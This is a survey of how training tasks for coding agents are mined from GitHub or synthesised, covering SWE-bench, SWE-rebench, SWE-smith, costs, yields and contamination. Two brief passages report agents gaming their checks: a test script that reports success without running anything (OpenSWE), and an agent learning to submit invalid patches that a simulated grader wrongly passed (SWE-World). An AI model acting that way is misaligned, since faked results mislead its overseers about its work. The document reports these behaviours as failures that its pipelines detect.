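# Real and synthetic task data for training software-engineering language models: realism, scale and contamination

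## What is a repository-level training task, and how does a model learn from it?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in steps, reading files, editing them, running commands and checking the results until it submits a finished change. Companies and university groups train these agents on repository-level tasks. Each task sets a problem inside a complete software project, called a repository, and includes tests that automatically check whether a proposed change solves it. Earlier tasks for code models mostly asked for a short, self-contained function. In a repository-level task, the model must first find the few relevant lines in a codebase that may have hundreds of thousands.

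Researchers either mine the tasks from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, or generate them. To mine a task, they pair a reported problem with the developer's fix. To generate one, they might break working code on purpose and ask the model to repair it. It is still unclear which kind trains better agents, and at what cost. Published scores are poor evidence when the benchmark and the training data draw on the same public code.

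### The parts of a task

On GitHub, an issue is a post that reports a bug or requests a feature, and a pull request is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers may accept and merge. A mined task is built from an issue and the pull request that resolved it. It includes the issue text, a snapshot of the repository before the fix, and an environment. The environment is a container, an isolated software installation in which the project and its dependencies run the same way each time. The task also includes a reference solution, called the gold patch, which is a list of lines to add and delete. Two groups of tests are used for grading. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the correct change is made. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, so they catch a repair that breaks something else. The agent gets the snapshot, the issue text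 and free use of the environment, but it never sees the gold patch or the fail-to-pass tests.

An invented example shows the parts at work. A small Python library for restaurants has a function that divides a bill, counted in cents, among the guests:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

For example, a function `split_bill` divides a bill in cents with `//`, which discards the remainder. A user opens an issue: "split_bill(1000, 3) gives three shares of 333. One cent is missing." A maintainer rewrites the function to hand out leftover cents one at a time, starting with the first guest, and adds a test that the three shares of 1,000 cents sum to 1,000. The rewrite is the gold patch. The new test is fail-to-pass because it fails on the old code, where the shares sum to 999, and passes on the new code. An older test, which checks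 that 900 cents split among three guests gives 300 each, is pass-to-pass because it passes before and after the rewrite.

Now an agent gets the snapshot and the issue. It searches for `split_bill`, runs it with the numbers from the complaint, edits the function and submits. Suppose its edit always adds one cent to the first share. The new test passes, since 334 + 333 + 333 = 1,000, but 900 cents now split into 301, 300 and 300, the old test fails, and the attempt counts for nothing. Suppose instead that it gives the whole remainder to the last guest. The shares are 333, 333 and 334, in a different order from the maintainer's, yet both tests pass and the attempt counts as solved. The grader runs the code and pays no attention to whether it resembles the gold patch. (Had the maintainer's test demanded the exact list 334, 333, 333, this perfectly good repair would have failed, although nothing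 in the issue settles who pays the extra cent.)

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, write the rule formally. Let C be the codebase, p the agent's patch, and U the set of all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Then

Resolved(p) = 1 if every test in U passes on C with p applied, and 0 otherwise.

Attempts earn no partial credit. An agent's resolve rate, which many papers call pass@1, is the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, found that 76.4% of the papers in their survey report it. Scores from several attempts look similar but measure something different. Song and colleagues' best model solves 61.4% of a standard benchmark in one attempt, 70.8% when a language model picks the most promising of eight attempts, and 76.2% if a task counts as solved when any of the eight succeeds.

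A score also depends on the harness (or "scaffold"), the software that gives the model its tools, feeds back their output and ends the attempt. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model in two harnesses, with no training in between. It solved 8.3% of the 500 GitHub tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with the first harness and 37.2% with the second. In the first, it rarely finished, and about 96% of its attempts hit the limit on turns. A much larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 66.5% in both. The SWE-bench website ranks whole systems, model and harness together, and keeps a separate "Bash Only" comparison for the models themselves. Experiments can therefore compare two training datasets only if the harness stays fixed.

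### Learning by imitation and learning by trial

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action the agent took and everything it saw in response. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns by imitating trajectories. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts each task, often several times. The researchers run the tests, discard the failed attempts and train a weaker model, the student, on the rest. At each step, the student receives the issue and the history so far, and training raises the probability it assigns to the teacher's next action. Tool output stays in the student's input, but the student is usually not trained to predict it.

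Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each about 19 turns long. Training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Some of the skills it had lacked were quite basic. Before training, it got stuck repeating the same action on 29.4% of the tasks, and this became less common after training.

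Imitation has a ceiling, since a student rarely does much better than its teacher, and a laboratory whose model is already the strongest has nobody to copy. Reinforcement learning removes the teacher. The model attempts the tasks itself, the test results serve as the reward, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less so. For FrogNano, Kim and colleagues let the model make eight attempts at each of 32 tasks before every update. They then weight each attempt by

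A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is the attempt's reward and the mean and deviation run over the eight attempts at that task. Leave aside a penalty that they add for long answers, and suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean is then 0.25, so each success pushes the model three times as hard as each failure, in the opposite direction. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the task teaches nothing in that round.

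A model that fails almost every task therefore learns little from trial and error, so teams often train by imitation first and add reinforcement learning afterwards. Song and colleagues reached 57.8% with fine-tuning alone and 61.4% after adding reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has spread fast. Of the representative models Jiang and colleagues list, none of the four from before February 2025 used it, while 24 of the 39 later ones did.

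Both routes work best with tasks that can be executed, because running the tests separates good attempts from bad ones. The results serve as the reward in reinforcement learning and the filter in fine-tuning. Some projects use other signals instead. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model change a repository, describe the change, and then try to reproduce it from the description alone. They ran no tests, and checked the second patch by the share of the first patch's lines it contained. At the scales they tried, stricter checking made hardly any difference to the student model. For reinforcement learning, *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project that rewarded a patch for its textual similarity to the human fix, a signal they consider superficial. In the restaurant bill example, a text comparison would mark down the repair that favours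 the last guest, even though it is correct.

### SWE-bench and the sets that copied it

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the task format that nearly everyone now uses, though they designed it mainly to test models rather than train them. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which suggested that the contributor had written a test for the fix. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped candidates that would not install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test, meaning one that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue has 195 words, the project has about 438,000 lines of non-test code, and the reference fix touches 33 lines. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96%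 of the tasks.

Some of those tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI screened them. It hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer judged that its issue text left out too much, that its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, or that it had some other major flaw. This removed 68.3% of the sample. From the remainder, OpenAI took as many tasks as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, then added others at random to reach 500.

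One task that survived concerns `kernS`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The issue gives a single input, `"(2*x)/(x-1)"`, and the error it triggers. The fail-to-pass test checks that the same input now produces the right expression, so the task is about as clean as a mined task can be.

This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the common benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases", but also withdraws the company's support for it because of faulty tests and leaked solutions. Research on training data still uses it, and most experiments that compare different kinds of task report results on it.

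Training sets adopted SWE-bench's task format and its standard of evaluation. Jimenez and colleagues had released a training set of 19,000 issue-and-fix pairs from 37 other projects, but without environments, so nobody could run an agent's solution to see if it worked. Pan and colleagues built environments, largely by hand, and used SWE-bench's own scripts to extract and validate tasks. They ended with 2,438 executable tasks from 11 Python projects. Benchmarks and training sets are now similar enough that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) groups them together as "SWE-bench-style datasets".

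The training tasks and the benchmark therefore come from the same public source. Jimenez et al. and Pan et al. both kept the benchmark's 12 projects out of their training tasks, but the models they fine-tuned had already been trained on large amounts of public text and code. When OpenAI launched Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably been exposed to the benchmark's material.

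### From real to generated

A task can be partly real and partly synthetic, because a dataset's makers decide separately where the code change, the issue text, the tests and the repository come from. Every part of Pan and colleagues' tasks is real. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from commits, the individual saved changes in a project's history, and has a model write the missing issue text. In SWE-smith, a program or a model damages working code, and the gold patch reverses the damage. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) asks an agent to add a feature and keeps the cases in which the agent accidentally breaks something. For FrogNano, a model writes almost the whole task.

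| Dataset | Made by | Code change | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Pan and colleagues | Human pull request | Human | Human |
| R2E-Gym | Jain and colleagues | Human commit | Model | Human where the commit has them, otherwise generated |
| SWE-smith | Yang and colleagues | Bug injected by a program or model | Model | The project's existing tests |
| BugPilot | Sonwane and colleagues | Accidental damage by an agent | Model | The project's existing tests |
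| FrogNano | Kim and colleagues | Model | Model | Fail-to-pass tests by a model, the rest existing |

All five use real repositories, but a model can write the project too, an approach that *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) explores. Other designs don't fit the columns well. SWE-Mirror, as summarized in *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), takes the pattern of a real issue and recreates it in a different but similar project. Mined tasks may also contain some machine-written text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that turn mined changes into runnable tasks, and a step that rewrites defective descriptions. Large producers use both mined and synthetic tasks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes one pipeline that mines pull requests and another that synthesizes bugs, and reports a yield of about 800,000 tasks.

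Papers disagree on whether R2E-Gym is synthetic. Jain and colleagues call their own recipe synthetic, and Yang and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, give the dataset the same label. Sonwane and colleagues, comparing bugs, class it as human-authored edits and contrast it with the synthetic SWE-smith. Both labels are defensible, since a person wrote the code change and a model wrote the description. But a finding that synthetic tasks train models as well as real ones shows much more if a program also made the bug than if a model wrote only the issue text.

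### Realism, scale and contamination

Three qualities make one set of training tasks better than another, and improving one tends to worsen the others. Realism is how closely the tasks resemble the work the agent will later do. A merged GitHub fix is the usual standard, but an imperfect one, because even issues written by people can differ from the requests an agent will receive. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared benchmark issues with developers' prompts to coding agents. Of the developers' prompts, 88% stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. When benchmark tasks were rewritten in the developers' style, the scores of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

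Scale covers the number of tasks, the number of projects they come from and the cost of adding more. SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks from 11 projects, and SWE-smith has about 50,000 from 128.

Contamination happens when a model is exposed during training to benchmark tasks, their solutions or closely related material. It can raise a benchmark score without making the agent better at new tasks. A dataset that appears to train a better agent may only overlap more with the benchmark, so comparing datasets on realism or scale is of little use until that overlap has been ruled out as the explanation.

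## How are training tasks mined from GitHub, and what limits the supply?

Very few of the code changes proposed on GitHub can become training tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) began with 29.5 million pull requests and finished with 32,079 tasks, about one for every 920. Miners all follow roughly the steps that produced SWE-bench. They choose repositories, match issues to merged pull requests, rebuild the software environment as it stood at the time, and run the tests before and after the fix. They lose candidates at every step, often for reasons unrelated to the quality of the change.

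Pan and colleagues made SWE-Gym, the first training set of real GitHub tasks that agents could run. They searched for Python repositories with more than 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), more than 500 pull requests and more than 100 contributors, and found 358 repositories with 64,689 pairs of issue and fix. They then concentrated on 11 repositories with many candidates, and built environments by working through installation files and documentation version by version. This took them about 200 hours, plus 10,000 hours of processor time. The environments for the 2,438 finished tasks fill 6 TB, or about 2.5 GB per task. Nearly a third of the tasks come from one project, the data-analysis library pandas. Most of the 64,689 pairs went unused because they had no environment, and later teams have mostly used language models to build environments.

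### From pull requests to candidates

SWE-rebench V2 covers 20 programming languages. Badertdinov and colleagues counted what was left after each stage:

| What a pull request needs to stay in | Pull requests left | Share of the row above | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (all collected) | 29,511,758 | | 145,306 |
| It includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% | 101,958 |
| It is also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% | 50,797 |
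| Its repository is active enough | 583,809 | 72% | 21,692 |
| The environment works and a test is fail-to-pass | 41,349 | 7% | 4,006 |
| The issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% | 3,701 |
| Three test runs give the same results | 32,079 | 97% | 3,617 |

The first two filters need almost no computing. As in SWE-bench, a pull request must change test files and be linked to an issue it resolved. Miners find the link by searching pull request titles and descriptions for a mention of resolving a particular issue, and fewer than one in ten pull requests with tests has such a mention. Developers fix many things that nobody reported, and a fix for a reported bug is also missed if its author doesn't mention the report.

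The first version of *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) applied more filters at this stage. It started from about 450,000 pull requests that already had a linked issue, in over 30,000 mostly Python repositories. It dropped any that were linked to several issues, had an issue text of ten characters or fewer, changed more than 15 files, or changed only tests. About 153,400 candidates, roughly a third, remained.

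Miners filter repositories mainly to save money on project setup, the next step, which costs the same whether a project yields one task or a hundred. For widely used languages such as Python, Java and Go, V2 takes only repositories with at least 25 stars and 15 closed issues, which keeps about 20% of the repositories and roughly 80% of the tasks. For rarer languages, which have fewer repositories to choose from, it requires only 10 stars and one closed issue. Miners usually also require a licence that permits reuse, and several teams exclude the repositories used in SWE-bench to limit contamination.

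### Rebuilding the old environment

Old code often will not install on a new machine. Many Python projects list the libraries they need without fixing the versions, so an installation today fetches newer releases that may not work with the old code. Projects in Java, Go, Rust or C++ also need the right compiler and build tools. Languages also change between versions. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prepared base containers for Python 2.7 and every version from 3.5 to 3.14 before trying to install anything for its dataset, OpenSWE.

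For the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues grouped tasks by project version, such as 1.2, and built one environment per group from its most recent commit. They assumed that dependencies stay compatible within a version. A language model picked out files likely to contain installation instructions, such as the README, and wrote up to three recipes. When a recipe failed, the model tried to repair it using the error log. This gave a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

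V2 gives the model a terminal. The agent installs a project, runs its tests, reads the errors and tries again, for about 25 turns on average. The resulting scripts work for every task from that repository. The agent had one attempt at each of the 21,692 repositories and succeeded in about a fifth. It sometimes chose the wrong language version, missed a system library, or mistook an incomplete setup for a finished one. No agent could have installed some of the projects, because they needed credentials for private package servers.

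Part of this loss comes from the limited budget for setup attempts. Badertdinov and colleagues also tested setup agents on 103 benchmark tasks in ten languages. The best configuration succeeded on 27% of the tasks with one attempt and 63% with ten. A fixed sequence of prompts, with no terminal, succeeded on 12% with one attempt and 16% with ten. All 103 tasks had a manual setup that was known to work, so the rest of GitHub is probably harder. Still, the model calls for V2 cost about $0.09 per repository, or $1,900 in total, so ten attempts at every repository would have cost under $20,000. Machine time for testing was the larger demand, with 583,809 container builds averaging 2.7 minutes, or 26,400 hours.

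V2 handles only projects that fit in a single container, which rules out systems that need several services or an external database. To build the Scale-SWE dataset, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, had a language model read each repository's README and discard unsuitable projects, such as tutorials and code that depends on a graphics processor. They also removed later git history from each environment so that an agent couldn't use it to look up the real fix.

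### Running the tests before and after

A pull request mixes the repair with its tests, so miners split it in two. In the restaurant example, the rewritten `split_bill` function goes into the solution patch, and the new test that the shares sum to 1,000 goes into the test patch. Miners apply only the test patch and run the tests, then add the solution patch and run them again. They keep the change only if at least one test is fail-to-pass. V2 repeats this three times and drops any task whose results change between runs, because an agent's reward on such a task would be random.

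The rule favours bug fixes. Tests for a new feature often call code that does not exist yet, so they cannot run on the old version. Changes that only make a program faster usually don't affect which tests pass. The Chinese company MiniMax therefore grades these changes differently (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026). For a new feature, it requires the gold patch to pass the newly added tests, and for an optimization, it looks for tests that run measurably faster after the change.

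In V2's table, failed installations and uninformative tests share a single row. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, counted them separately. They took 3,971 Python repositories from the most popular projects in each category of PyPI, the main index of Python packages, and formed pairs of commits, one from just before a pull request was merged and one from just after. They limited the size of the changes, then ran the tests on 102,582 pairs and kept 2,308, or 2.2%. The rest fell out as follows:

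- About 76,400 pairs (74.5%) showed no improvement in the tests.
- In about 21,300 (20.8%), the test run itself failed, for example by crashing or running out of time.
- About 2,600 (2.5%) failed during setup.

Liang and colleagues chose repositories with a standard test tool and an installation that fits in a container, which helps explain why so few pairs failed during setup. Most pairs ran, but their tests did not distinguish the old code from the new. For example, the code formatter Black is popular and well maintained, yet it produced no tasks from 294 candidates. One candidate changed Black's behaviour by making it preserve line endings when it rewrites a file, but the only test that ran on both versions passed on both, so the pair could not be used for training. The 2,308 remaining pairs come from only 311 of the 3,971 repositories.

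### Letting models write the missing parts

The two V2 filters that remove the most candidates before setup are the requirements for tests and for an issue. Neither requirement is needed if a model can write the missing tests or issue.

Zhao and colleagues mined tasks from GitHub on the largest scale. They collected 6 million merged pull requests from about 23,000 candidate repositories and used a language model to select the 1 million worth converting into tasks. One agent then built the environment, a second wrote tests and checked them by running them, and a third wrote the issue text. The third agent saw the tests as well as the pull request, because a test may call a function that does not exist yet and the issue text has to name it. This produced 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories. Four doctoral students checked 100 of them by hand and judged 94 valid. Fu and colleagues list only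 20,200 of the tasks, from 1,200 repositories, as released to other researchers.

For OpenSWE, Fu and colleagues still required each pull request to have a linked issue, but no longer required it to include tests. One agent explores the repository, another writes the container's build file, and a third writes the script that runs the tests, adding new tests where the pull request has gaps. A fourth reads the results and checks for cheating by the other agents, such as a script that reports success without running anything. The system processed 572,114 pull requests on 64 machines in about two weeks and produced 45,320 environments from 12,800 repositories.

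For a supplement to V2, Badertdinov and colleagues kept the developers' tests, reused the setups that already worked, and had a model write problem descriptions for pull requests that had no issue. This added more than 120,000 tasks, nearly four times as many as in the main set. These tasks come with installation instructions instead of ready-made containers, and their descriptions are less trustworthy. In a sample of 509, a language model judged that 23% revealed some detail of the implementation and that 12 descriptions gave away the solution outright.

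| Dataset | Made by | Candidates tried | Tasks kept | Share kept | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | Badertdinov and colleagues | 153,400 | 21,336 | 14% | 3,468 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Badertdinov and colleagues | 583,809 | 32,079 | 5% | 3,617 |
| Scale-SWE | Zhao and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 5,200 |
| OpenSWE | Fu and colleagues | 572,114 | 45,320 | 8% | 12,800 |
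| SWE-Next | Liang and colleagues | 102,582 | 2,308 | 2% | 311 |

The shares are a poor guide to which pipeline works best because each team had already filtered its candidates differently. Part of the yield of Scale-SWE and OpenSWE also comes from tests that developers did not write, and weak tests are a known problem even when developers write them.

### What a usable task costs

Few teams publish their spending, but Fu and colleagues report spending $891,000 to build 45,320 environments, or just under $20 each.

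Fu and colleagues then spent another $576,000 on finding out which environments were worth using. GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, attempted every task four times, and they kept successful trajectories only from tasks it had solved once or twice. They considered tasks it solved three or four times too easy to teach much. Tasks it never solved provided no successful trajectory to imitate, and might be impossible. This left about 9,000 environments and 13,000 trajectories. Construction alone cost $99 for each environment kept, and the full $1.47 million comes to about $163 each, eight times the cost of building one environment.

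That figure depends on which model sorted the environments. Some of the 36,000 rejected environments were too easy for GLM-4.7 but could still teach a weaker model, and a stronger teacher might solve some that GLM-4.7 never solved. The $20 is also hard to compare with the $1,900 that Badertdinov and colleagues paid for setup in V2. The $1,900 covers only model calls, and they set up each repository once, whereas Fu and colleagues had agents write and revise a build file and a test script for every pull request.

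The money spent on OpenSWE produced better agents, at least for smaller models. With the same recipe and harness, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified after training on OpenSWE and 50.2% after training on the first SWE-rebench. At 72 billion parameters, the scores were 66.0% and 63.4%. OpenSWE has more than twice as many tasks and nearly four times as many repositories, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of quantity from that of quality.

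Storage grows with the number of tasks. The containers for V2 take up 26.36 TiB, a little under 1 GB per task, whereas Liang and colleagues list 295 GB for SWE-smith's 50,000 injected bugs. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the model attempts each task many times, and every attempt needs its own running copy of the container.

Mined tasks can also stop working if online package servers change or the environment is moved to a different computer. When Fu and colleagues ran SWE-rebench on their own machines, the gold patch failed to run in some environments, and they cut the set from about 21,300 tasks to 18,800.

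### Sharing an environment, or doing without one

One remedy is to reuse environments. Zhao and colleagues build environments for at most ten pull requests per repository. They run the tests for each remaining pull request in the environment built for the pull request with the closest number, and discard those whose tests fail. This yields an average of 19 tasks per repository.

Liang and colleagues build one container for each repository and calendar quarter, which tasks from that quarter share, because a project's dependencies usually change far more slowly than its code. The container holds the Python interpreter and the installed libraries but none of the project's own code. When a task runs, the system copies in the right snapshot of the code. If the shared container does not work for a commit, they build one for that commit. The whole collection needed 1,273 of these quarterly containers,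 639 GB and 30 hours.

They estimate that a separate environment for every candidate would have taken 30.8 TB, assuming 300 MB each, but containers for the 98% of candidates that failed could be deleted. On the same assumption, one container for each of the 2,308 final tasks would take about 690 GB, barely more than they used. Sharing environments therefore saves much more space and building time during the search than in the finished dataset.

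SWE-Next argues that strict selection makes up for its dataset's small size. A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 3,700 SWE-Next trajectories solved 30.0% of SWE-bench Verified, against 26.8% for the same model trained on 3,300 trajectories from R2E-Gym. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.4% and 14.4%, respectively. However, the SWE-Next trajectories came from newer teacher models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, while those in R2E-Gym came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liang and colleagues ran a fairer test with 400 trajectories from each dataset, all produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 8.2% with SWE-Next and 7.8% with R2E-Gym, a difference of two tasks out of 500. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, it solved 20 with SWE-Next and 15 with R2E-Gym. Most of the advantage in the first comparison may well have come from the teacher models.

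*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the container with language models that predict what a program would have printed. The agent still reads and edits real files in a plain sandbox, since this needs no special software. When it runs a program or a test, a simulator model gets the command, the relevant code and the agent's changes so far, and writes the likely output, including any error messages. At the end, a second model acts as the test runner, writing a report on each test and then giving a verdict of pass or fail. Both simulators also see the gold patch, but the agent does not.

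Because they didn't need to install anything, Sun and colleagues could use pull requests that other miners throw away, and they collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories. When they graded final patches with real tests, the model MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks if its commands really ran and 60.2% with the best simulator. The simulated test runner agreed with the real tests 77% of the time, and about 22% of the patches it passed were wrong.

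These errors did little harm to training by imitation. Sun and colleagues used the same teacher and prompts to make two sets of 5,700 trajectories, one in containers and one in simulation. The models trained on them scored about the same, 51.4% and 52.2%. Reinforcement learning in simulation raised their main model from 52.0% to 55.0%, but was more sensitive to errors. When they used a test-runner model that output pass or fail without reasoning first, the agent soon learned to submit short, invalid patches that this model wrongly passed.

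The process still needs containers, because the simulators were trained on recordings of real container runs on SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench. Running a new task's tests to confirm that they fail before the fix and pass after it also requires a container.

### What the developers of large models disclose

Most frontier laboratories say little about their training tasks. Fu and colleagues describe industrial pipelines as "opaque with unreleased infrastructure", and companies that do publish an account often omit the numbers needed for comparison. MiniMax describes six mining stages, much like the steps above, and reports that agents build environments less reliably outside Python. Its pipeline covers more than ten languages, but the company describes the result only as "a large-scale training dataset". The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mining both pull requests and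 single commits, using agents to build the environments, and rewriting every task description.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering about 236,000 commits down to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks. The gold patch had to pass the tests and an empty submission had to fail them. The developers then selected for popular repositories and good code. Sometimes they kept only one task per repository, which discards much of the data but prevents a few large projects from dominating.

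Companies also use each other's tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pool made up of the developers' own tasks, tasks bought from vendors, and seven public collections, including SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. The developers rechecked tasks in their own training system, a sensible precaution given what happened when Fu and colleagues reran SWE-rebench.

Agents can raise the yield of mining, and models can write missing tests and descriptions, but a mined task still needs a code change that somebody made. According to *SWE-at-Scale*, the supply of such changes depends on the pace of software development and on which repositories are available. Some model developers already get more tasks from the same changes. MiniMax, for example, plants extra bugs in the code of its mined tasks and merges neighbouring commits into longer tasks. It also turns bug fixes into test-writing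 tasks, in which the agent has to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code.

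## How are training tasks generated instead?

Unlike a mined task, a generated one needs only a repository that currently installs and passes its tests. A program or a model can introduce a bug into one of the repository's functions. The tests that then fail are the fail-to-pass tests, and the gold patch reverses the change.

To make SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues built one environment per repository and then created hundreds of tasks inside it, whereas people who mine tasks find each task first and then try to build an environment for it.

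### One environment per repository

SWE-smith started with the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and dropped those with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars, along with the 12 SWE-bench projects. A coding agent then tried to install the latest version of each remaining project and get its tests running. A run took 17 steps and cost $0.72 on average. A researcher read the agent's log, wrote down the commands that had worked, and checked that more than 80% of the tests passed. This took between 3 and 20 minutes per project, and the researcher gave up on 17 projects.

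Working only with the latest version avoids installing old code, the hardest part of mining. It also saves storage, because all the bugs from a repository apply to the same version of the code and can share a container. The set has 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories, and its containers take up 295 GB. Yang and colleagues estimate that the same number of tasks in SWE-bench's format, with a container for each, would need 50 to 150 TB.

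### Five ways to break working code

Suppose the restaurant library now contains the maintainer's corrected function:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share, left = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left)
```

Here `divmod` gives the basic share and the number of leftover cents. The library has the same two tests as before. Splitting 1,000 cents three ways must give shares that sum to 1,000, and splitting 900 cents three ways must give shares of 300 each.

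Yang and colleagues call their simplest use of a language model "LM Modify". They give OpenAI's o3-mini a function and ask it to rewrite the function with a subtle bug that will break existing tests. Each prompt includes three hints drawn at random from a list, such as shifting a loop boundary by one or mishandling an empty input. The prompt also forbids comments about the bug, because the model tended to add them without this rule. In `split_bill`, the model might write `people` in place of `people - left`, so that splitting 1,000 cents among three guests produces four shares.

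"LM Rewrite" uses bugs that a model makes by accident. A program deletes the body of a function and gives the model the rest of the file, including the function's header and its docstring (the short description under the header). The model then tries to write the function correctly, and its attempt becomes a task only if it contains a bug. For example, it might return `[total // people] * people`, which loses the cent again.

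Procedural modification introduces bugs with a program instead of a model. The program parses a function into a syntax tree, which represents the code's loops, conditions and expressions as connected nodes, and applies one of 13 fixed changes, such as deleting a loop, swapping the two branches of an if/else, changing a number by one, or turning a plus into a minus. For example, changing `share + 1` to `share - 1` would make the shares of 1,000 cents sum to 998. The program skips very simple functions, such as those that only return a stored value. It changes each matching spot only with a set probability, so that the bug does not become too hard to repair.

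"PR Mirror" is the closest of the five strategies to mining. Yang and colleagues collect real pull requests, mostly from 2023 onward, and undo each one in today's code. Standard version-control commands usually fail at this because the surrounding lines have moved, even though the change itself is still in the file. Instead, a language model gets the old change and the current file, and rewrites the file without the change. In the restaurant library, this would bring back the original bug. A pull request needs neither a linked issue nor new tests, because a model can write the issue text and the project's current tests can reveal the bug. As a check, Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from the web framework Django. They recreated 92, of which 84 broke exactly the same tests as the originals and eight broke only some of them.

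The last strategy combines bugs that already work as tasks. Most model-written and procedural bugs affect a single function, so a program merges two to five of them from the same file or nearby files. Yang and colleagues kept to nearby files because 75% of the SWE-bench tasks that edit several files stay within one folder of the source code.

### What survives the tests, and at what price

Every candidate then goes through the same filter, which applies the bug, runs the project's tests for up to two minutes, and keeps the candidate if at least one previously passing test now fails. About half of the 100,074 candidates passed. In the table, the cost of a finished task is the cost per candidate divided by the yield, plus 2.54 cents for issue text.

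| Strategy | Candidates | Tasks kept | Yield | Cost per candidate | Cost per finished task | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | 31,950 | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3.2¢ | 3 |
| LM Rewrite | 11,908 | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 13.8¢ | 24 |
| Procedural | 38,866 | 15,641 | 40.2% | 0 | 2.5¢ | 5 |
| PR Mirror | 6,934 | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 18.9¢ | 14 |
| Combined bugs | 10,416 | 10,092 | 96.9% | 0 | 2.5¢ | 11 |

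The line counts are approximate, since an appendix to the same paper gives larger medians, such as 20 lines for reversed pull requests. Combined bugs cost nothing extra only because their parts already exist, and many of those parts are also separate tasks.

A candidate fails the filter either because the new code still works or because no test covers it. LM Rewrite has a lower yield than LM Modify because the model is asked to write correct code. Among the procedural changes, swapping the branches of an if/else breaks a test 49% of the time, while shuffling the order of the methods in a class does so 1.9% of the time, because that order rarely matters in Python. Repositories with poor test coverage also yield less. In 10 of the 128 repositories, fewer than a quarter of the candidates survived.

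Yang and colleagues estimate that 1,000 rewritten functions with issue text would cost about $65, based on 3.93 cents for each bug plus 2.54 cents for its description. But 3.93 cents is the cost of a candidate, and 65% of candidates fail the filter. Each surviving bug therefore costs 3.93 / 0.35, or 11.2 cents. A finished task costs about 14 cents and 1,000 cost nearly $140, which is still very cheap. Reversed pull requests are the most expensive because the model has to rewrite whole files.

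A model writes the issue text from the damaging change, the source code of one randomly chosen fail-to-pass test, and the output of the failing test run. The text should resemble a GitHub issue and include code that reproduces the problem. Yang and colleagues report spending $1,360 on the whole dataset: $1,000 on bugs, $160 on setting up repositories, and $200 on issue text for about 10,000 of the bugs. Describing the other 40,000 at the same price per bug would add about $1,000.

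Unlike mined tasks, SWE-smith tasks include the fail-to-pass tests in the repository, so the agent can run them to find out what is broken. Yang and colleagues recommend the tasks for training and not for evaluation, for this reason and because they did not check the issue text for missing information or leaked solutions.

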